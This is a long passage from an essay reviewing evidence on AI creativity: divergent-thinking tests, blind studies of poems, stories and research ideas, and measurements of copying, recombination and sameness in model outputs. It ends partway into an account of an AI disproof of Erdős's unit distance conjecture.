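*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who score well on the Divergent Association Task also tend to do well on the Alternative Uses Task and on some problems that require insight. Researchers disagree about how well such results predict creative work outside the laboratory. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls divergent thinking a reliable indicator of real achievement, whereas *The Limits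 of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) says that its link with creativity remains unproven even in people. The relationship is probably moderate, as *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) describes it, while warning against equating divergent thinking with creativity itself. Runco and colleagues reported in 2010 that childhood scores on the Torrance tests were moderately correlated with people's personal creative achievements fifty years later, but not with their public ones.

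All of these correlations come from people. A talent for listing unrelated words may go along with other creative abilities in people but with little else in a language model. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues make the related point that many of the tests assume memory limits that models do not share.

The models' training text may also have included material about the tests. For decades, psychologists have published papers on tasks such as listing unusual uses for a brick, often with sample answers and scores. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, note that nobody outside the companies knows whether a commercial model's training text included these tasks. They would treat the models' measured advantage on the classic tests as an upper bound until researchers repeat the comparisons with new tasks.

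The lack of validation is a problem for low scores as well as high ones. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) points out that either may not be good evidence of what a model can create. A sceptic who dismisses the tests when models outscore people therefore cannot cite them when people do better.

### A hundred thousand people and ten words

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues published the largest comparison in January 2026. They compared language models with 100,000 English-speaking volunteers on the Divergent Association Task. Half the volunteers were women, and equal numbers came from each of five age groups. They had heard of the test through the news, social media or word of mouth and taken it on its website. The main analysis covered nine models, including GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, and a wider analysis added models released up to June 2025. The researchers started 500 new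 conversations with each model.

GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro was statistically indistinguishable from that average. But no model, including the newer ones, matched the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored even higher. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, its average rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of human scores.

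If the scores followed a bell curve, the top half's average would be at about the 79th percentile and the top tenth's at about the 96th. The models' failure to match the top half therefore means only that none outscored roughly four in five people. The researchers also chose the top tenth using the same scores they then compared, so part of its lead is luck. They did not select each model's highest-scoring lists in the same way.

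A second large study suggests that the best people nevertheless outscore the best models. Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and colleagues collected lists from 10,000 people on four continents and 200,000 lists from models. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), people and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and models' scores only from 70 to 85. The models also repeated themselves far more than people did. Shen thinks the equal averages make sense because models learn from human data and so "should score the same as us". But the same reasoning would predict that models perform at the human average on everything, and GPT-4 passed a bar exam.

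Earlier and later studies reached quite different results. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people. That result depended heavily on a single answer, because GPT-4 was set to always choose the most probable next token, which gives essentially one list. Newer models have not clearly improved. GPT-4-turbo did worse than GPT-4 in the Montreal study. In October 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported on 35 models, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the newest, and found that larger models scored higher up to a point, but with shrinking gains.

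Zhuo and colleagues call this "diminishing returns", which is if anything too mild, because their fitted curve peaks at about 100 billion parameters (a model's adjustable settings) and then falls. The curve implies a score of about 75 for a ChatGPT model of the size they assume for GPT-5.4, compared with an average of 80.9 for the people in their sample. I would not rely on the exact score for the model, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size and the type of curve they fitted has to bend down somewhere.

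| Study | People | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ding, 2023 | An existing human sample | GPT-4 and others | GPT-4 above 96% of people |
| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, January 2026 | 100,000 | Releases up to June 2025 | Some models above the human average, none level with the top half |
| Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026 | 10,000 | Several, 200,000 responses | Equal averages, with a much narrower range for models |
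| Zhuo and colleagues, October 2026 | 26,585 | 35, including GPT-5.4 | Gains from size shrink and then appear to reverse |

Language models became far better at mathematics and programming over these three years. If they got no better at listing unrelated words, the task probably doesn't measure most of what matters for creative work in those fields. Developers had little reason to train models for this task.

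### Pooling the studies

The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants, covering laboratory tests, creative writing, product ideas and other tasks. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. AI scored slightly lower than unaided people (g = −0.05), but the difference was not statistically significant. On the Divergent Association Task, a gap of that size would be about a third of a point.

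*Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2025) pooled 17 experiments and found a small difference in AI's favour that was not statistically significant. AI ideas at first seemed more original, but this result came from a few studies with very large effects.

Both analyses cover studies from early 2025 at the latest, mostly of models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are already out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Huang and colleagues reviewed work up to June 2026 but thought the studies differed too much to pool. They report that on divergent-thinking tests alone, models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, with g ranging from about 0.5 to 2.6. Differences in the tasks partly explain the contrast with Holzner's near-zero figure, since models do less well at writing stories than at listing unusual uses for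 a brick.

The results also depend heavily on the design of the experiment, because a model can produce dozens of ideas in seconds, and the best of fifty ideas will usually be better than the best of five. In one comparison of GPT-4 with 151 people, researchers let the model write as many answers as it could, then sampled from them to match the number each person gave. The model did much better than the people. In another study, researchers limited the AI to the same number of ideas from the start, and it had only a moderate advantage.

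The people in these studies may not have been trying very hard. Many were crowd workers paid for a short online task, with little reason to spend ten minutes thinking of uses for a brick. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, a 2025 replication, gives its main finding in its title. The choice of raters can also skew the results. In *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026), AI answers to the Alternative Uses Task scored higher for originality than human ones, but two AI programs did the rating, and earlier research had found that such programs can favour AI text.

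Isaacs (2026), in *Is AI more creative than humans?*, interviewed two researchers who had worked on the same study but disagreed about what it meant. In the study, AI models produced "significantly more original" ideas than people. Asked who was more creative, the surgeon Mohit Bhandari answered "Humans", and added that researchers do not know whether their measures of creativity are accurate. Goran Calic, who studies management, said the answer depended on the kind of output, and that many arguments against AI creativity belonged to "the denial stage".

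### Poems and stories judged blind

A finished poem is closer to what most people mean by creativity than a list of nouns is. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-expert readers poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, along with ChatGPT's imitations. The readers correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They attributed the AI poems to a person more often than the poets' own work. In a second experiment, readers also rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Hiding who wrote each poem matters in these comparisons because people tend to rate a poem lower when they believe a machine wrote it.

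Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were simpler, so readers who knew little about poetry could understand them at once, and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence. This seems plausible, and it limits what the result can show. The result does refute the claim that a machine could not write poems that ordinary readers value. But the poems imitated named poets, so they are poor evidence of originality, and preferring the easier poem is not the same as judging it better.

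Language models have done less well when experts judged their writing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study that adapted the Torrance tests to fiction, in which stories by language models passed the tests three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers. They also cite a contest between GPT-4 and the award-winning novelist Patricio Pron, which Pron won comfortably. Literary critics and scholars rated the stories using criteria based on Boden's definition of creativity. Both studies date from 2024 or earlier.

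A newer study suggests that the experts' preference depended partly on how people were using the models. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers with graduate training in creative writing, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, both as imitations of the author and for the quality of the writing.

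This reversal makes it risky to treat an expert's verdict on one chatbot as a verdict on language models in general. But the task was again imitation, and the model needed the author's own books to win, so someone who thinks that machines can only copy could accept the result without changing their mind.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for readers because they measure some properties of a text but do not show whether a reader would find it creative. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used software to measure how widely the meanings of the words in a text range. People scored higher than the models on both haiku and film synopses, but further analysis suggested that their haiku may have scored higher partly because they strayed further from nature, the traditional subject of haiku. On a second measure, which counts a text as more complex if it is harder to compress, people again scored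 higher on haiku, but the models scored higher on synopses.

### Research ideas, before and after the work

A research idea has an advantage over a poem as a test case because someone can carry it out and see whether it works. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language models, and 49 of them wrote proposals on set topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a large pool of proposals on the same topics and ranked them. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style to keep reviewers from guessing the source from the prose.

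Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. They rated the AI proposals slightly lower for feasibility. This was stronger evidence than a high score on a test of listing uses for a brick, since the judges were specialists and the task was part of their job. However, the human proposals may not have represented the writers' best ideas, because most writers came up with theirs for the study, and researchers generally keep their best ideas for their own papers.

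Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed this up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned human and AI proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the results blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. This erased the AI ideas' original lead, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

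The standard definition of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness, helps explain this result. Reviewers can see whether a proposal looks original, but they have to guess whether it will be effective, and they seem to have overestimated the effectiveness of the AI proposals. The same problem probably affects many of the other comparisons in which judges rate ideas that nobody tries out. For example, a suggested use for a brick might score well for originality but not work in practice.

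The follow-up covered only 43 projects, so it cannot show that people have better research ideas in general, and the model that produced the AI proposals is now more than two years old. Newer models have done well on LiveIdeaBench, which asks for scientific ideas in response to a single keyword. Huang and colleagues report that it covers more than 40 models and 1,180 keywords, and that general intelligence scores predict performance on it poorly. But other language models judge the ideas and nobody carries them out, so the benchmark has the weakness that the follow-up exposed. For current models, results that people can check, such as proofs, are much better evidence than ratings of proposals.

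### Who chose the task

In nearly all these experiments, a researcher chooses the brick, the poet or the topic and writes the prompt. This makes the comparison fair, but, as in Riedl's test, whoever sets the task has already done part of the creative work. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) shows how large that part can be. It had people rate images on originality, vividness and other qualities. Visual artists' images scored highest, followed by those of non-artists and of an image generator given human ideas, which were statistically level. Images from the same kind of generator without human ideas scored lowest.

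The generator performed like an ordinary person when a person supplied the idea, and clearly worse when no one did. Both deserve some credit for the first result, because the person supplied the idea and the generator turned it into a picture.

Scores for responses to a fixed prompt can show that a machine's product is new and valuable to the people who judge it. They can therefore test the claim that machines cannot produce creative things, and the blind studies are strong evidence against that claim. The scores imply little about the process, as Huang and colleagues note, so they are not evidence about the intentional agency condition.

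The tests also do not show whether a machine would pick a problem worth working on, which was the complaint of the researcher who spoke to Häggström. They do not show this for the human participants either, who were also told what to do. The contest with Pron came closest to testing it. Pron and GPT-4 each proposed 30 titles, and both then wrote stories for all 60. When each side also writes from the other's titles, researchers can judge the choice of subject separately from the writing, and they could do the same with scientific questions.

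## Measurements of copying, recombination and sameness

A story that readers like in a blind test could still consist mostly of other people's work. This is the worry behind the recombination objection, that generative models only rearrange human work. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave a related charge its best-known slogan when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares such models to a blurry JPEG of the web. Comparing outputs with training data cannot show whether a model grasps meaning, but it can test four claims that people make under these slogans:

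- A model's outputs are stored copies.
- They are patchworks of stored pieces.
- They never leave the range of the training data.
- They are all alike.

### Stored copies

Models sometimes store copies of their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that people can extract long, nearly word-for-word passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. But a model may seldom copy in ordinary use, even if someone can extract passages from it deliberately. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) lists strings that models reproduced when no one was trying to extract them. Many are stock phrases, such as "as the sun dipped below the horizon", which human novelists also use.

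In theory, image generators should only copy their training data. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why, and how real networks avoid this, in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

Engineers fade the training images as they add noise, and the network in effect learns a "score", which is the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. For a finite training set, the perfect score has an exact formula:

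s(**x**) = (1/σ²) × Σᵢ wᵢ (a**φ**ᵢ − **x**)

Here **x** is the noisy picture, **φ**ᵢ is the *i*-th training image, *a* is how far the images have faded, σ² is the variance of the noise, and wᵢ is the probability that **x** started out as **φ**ᵢ. Each training image therefore pulls the picture towards itself, and the more likely it is to be the origin, the harder it pulls. As the picture moves closer to one image, that image becomes a more likely origin, so its pull grows.

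If the squared distances from a noisy picture to two faded training images are 10 and 12, and the noise variance is 1, the nearer image has a weight of 73% and the other 27%. When the variance falls to 0.1, the same distances give the nearer image a weight of more than 99.99%. By the end, the picture has turned into one of the training images. A network that learned the perfect score could produce only training images, so any originality must come from its failure to learn that score.

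### Mosaics of small patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The first is locality, which means the network calculates the change to each pixel from a small window around it. The second is translation symmetry, which means it does the same calculation everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. They worked out the best score that a network with these limits could learn. It is much like the perfect score, except that each window has its own weights and the candidates are small patches from anywhere in any training image.

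With translation symmetry alone, the network could produce only shifted copies of its training images. If it had only locality, it could mix patches from different images, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. With both, it can fill one corner of a new picture with a patch from the middle of one training image and the opposite corner with a patch from another. The number of possible mosaics of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

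In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black and one all-white image, and the window is three pixels by three. A picture is valid if every pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. A black stripe two pixels wide on a white background is valid because each black pixel's window holds six black pixels and three white ones. A stripe one pixel wide is not, because each black pixel's window holds only three black pixels and six white ones. The picture with the wider stripe is new, since neither training image contains a stripe, but each of its pixels has the colour of the training patch closest to its window.

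To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on small pictures of digits, clothes, objects and faces. They measured how the window shrinks as the noise clears, put those sizes into their formula, and gave the formula and the network the same starting noise. The median r² between the formula's picture and the network's, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the network and the images. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one trouser leg doesn't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

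The theory is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect one another. Many modern image generators use these layers. On one network with attention, the theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. That network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic, and the theory does not explain how. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to diffusion models that work on discrete tokens, but it also assumes small windows.

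Researchers also disagree about where the locality comes from. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues found that it can arise from the statistics of the training images, without the network's design imposing it. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of celebrities:

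| Network | Pictures it produced |
|---|---|
| Standard design, which shrinks the image three times | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Shrinks the image four times | Mostly copies of the training photographs |
| Shrinks the image twice | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Edges of the image wrap around | Faces that ignore position in the frame |

All the variants used the same data, so data alone cannot explain why only some of them copied. The last two also had the same window size as the standard one, so window size cannot be the whole explanation either. Training time also matters. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) finds that networks learn to make good pictures before they start to memorise, so engineers can avoid copies by stopping training early enough.

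The network's originality comes from failing to learn the perfect score for its training set. This failure need not count against it, because engineers actually want the perfect score for all possible faces, which would produce new faces. A network that departs from the training-set score in the right way can come closer to that score.

These results refute the claim that image generators only store and return copies, though they show that some designs do. The patchwork claim is nearly literally true of small convolutional networks, but the final patches are only a few pixels wide, so the process is very different from cutting an eye from one photograph and a nose from another.

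### How much of a text is already on the web

For language models, the best-known measurement of patchwork is the Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. It measures how much of a text someone could assemble from passages already on the web. For a given length *L*, the uniqueness of a text **x** is the share of its words that do not belong to any run of *L* or more words found in a reference collection. The index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

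Creativity Index = Σ uniq(**x**, *L*)

Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one run of eight words that also occurs on the web, and no other matching run longer than four words. For *L* from 5 to 8, the eight matching words count as unoriginal, so uniqueness is 12/20, or 0.6. For *L* of 9 or 10, nothing matches, so uniqueness is 1. The index is the sum over lengths from 5 to 10, which is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 1 = 4.4 out of a possible 6.

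Lu and colleagues gave models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 the opening sentence of a human text to continue, then compared the human and model texts with 900 million web documents. When they counted only exact matches, the human texts scored higher for originality than the models' texts, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

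The people in this comparison were published novelists, popular poets and famous speakers, so the gap does not show that models write less originally than most people. Scores also vary widely among human writers. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, a larger gap than the poets' lead over the models.

Much of the models' shortfall seems to come from the later training that rewards answers people prefer. For novels, that training reduced the index by an average of 30% on exact matches. Setting the trained models' score at 1 puts the human novelists at 1.52 and the same models before preference training at about 1.43, only 6% behind the novelists. The calculation is rough because Lu and colleagues averaged over different sets of models for the two figures. Some of the models' unusual wording before preference training may also have been clumsy. But the
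 result suggests that learning from web text does not by itself force a model to repeat that text.

The novelists also recombined a good deal of existing text, though less than the models did. Lu and colleagues ran a version of their measurement that counts close paraphrases as matches. For each text, they looked for the 50 web documents that covered the most of it. Those documents accounted for about 67% of the words in the models' fiction and 43% in the human fiction, counting matching passages of at least five words.

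The reference collection was too old for a fair test of GPT-4, so Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4's output with text by other language models. People scored 30% higher than GPT-4. This comparison favours people because models tend to write alike, so the result is better evidence that models resemble each other than that they copy people.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether new wording is a good sign of creativity. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of fiction closely and judged individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and suited its context. Expressions with newer wording were more likely to be judged creative, but even in the newest quarter, the writers judged only about 9% creative. That share is less surprising given that they found only about 7% of all expressions original.

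GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored high for new wording but did not fit its context. A person's line, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", struck a reader as creative even though it used common word sequences. The odds of the writers judging an expression creative were about half as high for the models' expressions as for those in the human passages, which came from *New Yorker* fiction. The result was similar for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but each contributed only five passages.

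So the patchwork claim is partly right about text. The models in these studies reused more existing wording than accomplished writers did, but they also produced new wording. The amount they reused is weak evidence of whether a particular line was good.

### Leaving the range of the data

Whether outputs can leave the range of the training data depends on what "range" means. If it means the set of training examples, the striped picture is already outside it. Outputs can also easily fall outside the range in the sense of the spread of the examples. Levine and Weiss show that a diffusion model with the simplest possible network, a linear one, produces pictures that follow a bell curve with the same mean and covariance as the training images. Because a bell curve has no cutoff, some pictures will be more extreme in some respect than anything in the training set. Random noise would also produce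 extreme pictures, so this is not much of an achievement.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model can find new things that obey a rule it was given only through examples. It uses small artificial tasks because nobody can easily check whether a model trained on the whole internet has produced an original idea. Two of the tasks imitate what Boden calls combinational creativity, and two imitate exploratory creativity.

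One of the combinational tasks resembles the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects two things that do not otherwise go together. In the task, each "parent" symbol has several "children". The training examples are triples, with two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to produce new triples of this sort, and its score is

(number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training set) / (number of outputs).

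The efficient method is to pick a parent first and then any two of its children, just as a comedian thinks of the punchline first. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that training on the next token steers a model away from this method. By the time the model has to predict the parent, both children are already in front of it, so it can look up the parent they share without learning to plan around it. Instead, it has to learn which children can follow which others. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child links but nearly 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model that has seen only some of those pairs tends to repeat them.

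The experiments fit this account. When models trained on the next token scored badly, it was usually because they repeated training examples, rather than because they produced nonsense. Two changes helped:

- Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the earlier ones. This raised the score of a model with two billion parameters nearly fivefold on the combinational tasks. Small diffusion models, which fill in all the tokens together, also beat next-token models of similar size, by up to five times.
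- Putting a meaningless random string before each training example, and a fresh one before each request. The model then gave varied answers even when it always chose the most probable next token. Nagarajan and colleagues do not fully understand why this works.

Next-token training was an inefficient way to learn to produce new triples, but the result does not show that it can never work. Nagarajan and colleagues expect its disadvantage to shrink with more data. They did not test models that reason at length or models trained with rewards for correct answers. On an ordinary summarising task, predicting several tokens helped only slightly, and not always.

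Every valid triple also follows the rule behind the training examples, so the tasks cannot show whether a model could invent a new rule, which is the ability Franceschelli and Musolesi say is missing. Solving an open problem is a harder test of originality than producing a new triple, even if the proof stays within accepted axioms. Programs such as AlphaZero had no human examples to copy or recombine.

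### Are the outputs all alike?

Stories could each differ from everything in the training data and still closely resemble one another. The best-known evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike was published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. Each writer therefore has a reason to use the AI even if readers as a group get less variety.

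Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied what models write on their own. For their main analysis, they gave each of 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared pairs of answers using the same cosine measure as the Divergent Association Task, but here a high number means that two answers are alike.

In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues also describe a smaller cluster of answers in which time is a weaver.

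*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) identifies several problems with this evidence. Jiang and colleagues' reference point, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, is for answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, for example, may well score above 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The measure therefore accounts for some of the apparent sameness, but not all of it.

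The critique also confirms that the models gave repetitive answers to this request. In the original data, 90% of the answers compared time to a river and 3% compared it to weaving. In a new sample from 15 newer models, 80% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics, and the answers about time were among the least varied, so time was a favourable example for the hivemind claim.

People have also called time a river since Heraclitus, but Schaeffer and colleagues had no human metaphors for comparison. They tried to collect some from paid online workers, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Wang, Shen and colleagues did include people in their comparison of ten-word lists, and the models repeated themselves far more than the people did. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that six models taking the same test drew on average a quarter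 of their answers from their own ten most frequent words, and that "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words for all three families of models.

It is less clear whether this sameness has spread to what people publish. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction and found that vocabulary became more varied. Papers shared about 10% more four-word phrases from 2021 to 2025 than in the decade before, but the rise began before these tools were available. Researchers revise their papers heavily, though, and a study of vocabulary cannot show whether their ideas have converged.

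### Restoring variety

Several results from 2026 suggest that sameness is not an unavoidable result of learning from human text, because adjustments made after that learning can reduce it. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that engineers can recover much of a model's variety, while keeping the quality of its answers high, by returning some of its layers to the settings they had before the later rounds of training. The model must therefore have had that variety before those rounds. This agrees with the fall in the Creativity Index after preference training.

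One likely cause is that the people who rate answers prefer familiar ones, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A model trained on their ratings learns to give the typical answer. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples can also leave a model's answers more varied than the examples it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

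Other researchers change the training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for giving different answers only if they are good, since rewarding difference alone would encourage irrelevant ones. The method in *CreativityNeuro* adjusts a trained model's weights, which cut the share of each model's words that came from its ten most common by about 10 percentage points.

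Users can also prompt models for more varied answers. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of one joke. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for many answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. By one measure, this more than tripled the variety of the answers. Among answers that a labelling program could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were better.

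### From "recombines" to "not creative"

A model that only recombined human work could still be creative if recombining can be creative, and Boden counts combination as one of the three kinds of creativity. Her cartoon of a mayor with a newt's tail contains nothing new except the combination. Similarly, the writer of the line about the bottom of the heart put ordinary phrases where they had an unexpected effect.

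A defender of the objection could reply that joining larger pieces of text, such as whole paragraphs, is less creative than joining words. That is reasonable, but it makes the objection a matter of degree, and the measurements then place the models behind accomplished novelists, not in a separate category from them. A defender could also reply that people understand what they combine and intend the result. That may be true, but the argument then depends entirely on understanding or intention, and not on how much of the text was already on the web.

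The sameness claim has the best support of the four, provided that it is about what models do by default. It is also the only one about a collection of outputs, so it cannot show that a particular poem is uncreative. If a chatbot says that time is a river, the metaphor is still apt, but Boden also requires surprise, and an answer that most other chatbots would have given will surprise few readers. Someone who asks for fifty metaphors and keeps the strangest good one may still get something creative, though part of the credit then belongs to them for choosing it.

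## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

A model cannot copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Researchers who use open problems therefore avoid the main difficulty with poems and stories, which is having to compare each output with an enormous collection of text. There is also less room for dispute about quality, because experts or a program such as Lean can check a proof step by step, whereas a reviewer can overrate a research proposal that later fails.

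This evidence has weaknesses too. A problem may be open only because few people have tried to solve it, and most of the ideas in a solution may already be in print. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that the public record has a severe reporting bias. Only successes get announced, and companies often leave out how many attempts they made or how much people helped.

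The First Proof project, which Tao describes, avoids most of these problems. Mathematicians contribute research-level questions whose answers they know but have never posted online. Four AI systems, using models that were public by 28 May 2026, attempted a batch of ten, and experts refereed the answers. Seven of the ten questions received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per question. Somebody had already answered these questions, so the test is better evidence of how often AI succeeds than of how difficult a problem it can solve. Famous open problems are better evidence of the difficulty AI can handle.

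### Programs that propose and check

The best-known early results came from systems that paired a language model with an automatic evaluator. Google DeepMind applied one such system, FunSearch (2023), to cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to all zeros. The strings are added digit by digit, and each sum is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 3. For example, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, but including 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 33, which becomes 00.

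Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. With eight digits there are 6,561 strings, and no computer could try every collection of them. Using only 0s and 1s always works and gives a cap set of 256, and people had found one of 496. FunSearch found one of 512. Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, describes how:

1. People write a program that builds a cap set, but leave out the function that decides which strings to prefer.
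2. A language model trained on computer code writes that function.
3. An evaluator runs the program, rejects the result if three strings add up to zero, and otherwise scores it by its size.
4. A database stores the valid programs, and some of the best go into the next prompt as examples to improve on.

The system repeated this about a million times. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extended the approach from single functions to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method, which dated from 1969. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

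Both systems depend on scoring answers quickly and automatically, so they suit problems where the answer is an object that can be made larger or more efficient than the last one. Most conjectures cannot be scored this way, because there is no automatic measure of how good a partial proof is. The results of 2026 came mostly from models that reason at length in ordinary language.

### The unit distance problem

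In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 points one unit away, which makes about 6*n* pairs, since each pair has two ends. The distance √325 gives 24 neighbours and about 12*n* pairs, because 325 = 1² + 18² = 6² + 17² = 10² + 15².

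Erdős reached n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, by choosing numbers with more and more such sums. The term c/log log n shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, so the exponent must always approach 1, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

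On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version, with comments from each of them, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then used OpenAI's coding tool to improve the write-up.

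### From a grid to larger number systems

Points in the plane correspond to complex numbers, and a square grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. A number field is a more general system of this kind that allows additional numbers, such as √5. Its degree is roughly the number of independent ingredients it has.

Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why experts could easily have missed the next step. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger regions of it. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. OpenAI's model instead kept the region at a fixed size and let the degree of the field grow without limit.

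In the fields that the proof uses, each number has *f* versions, one for each way of placing the field in the complex plane (counting mirror images once). Listing all the versions turns the number into a point with *f* complex coordinates. The construction then has four steps:

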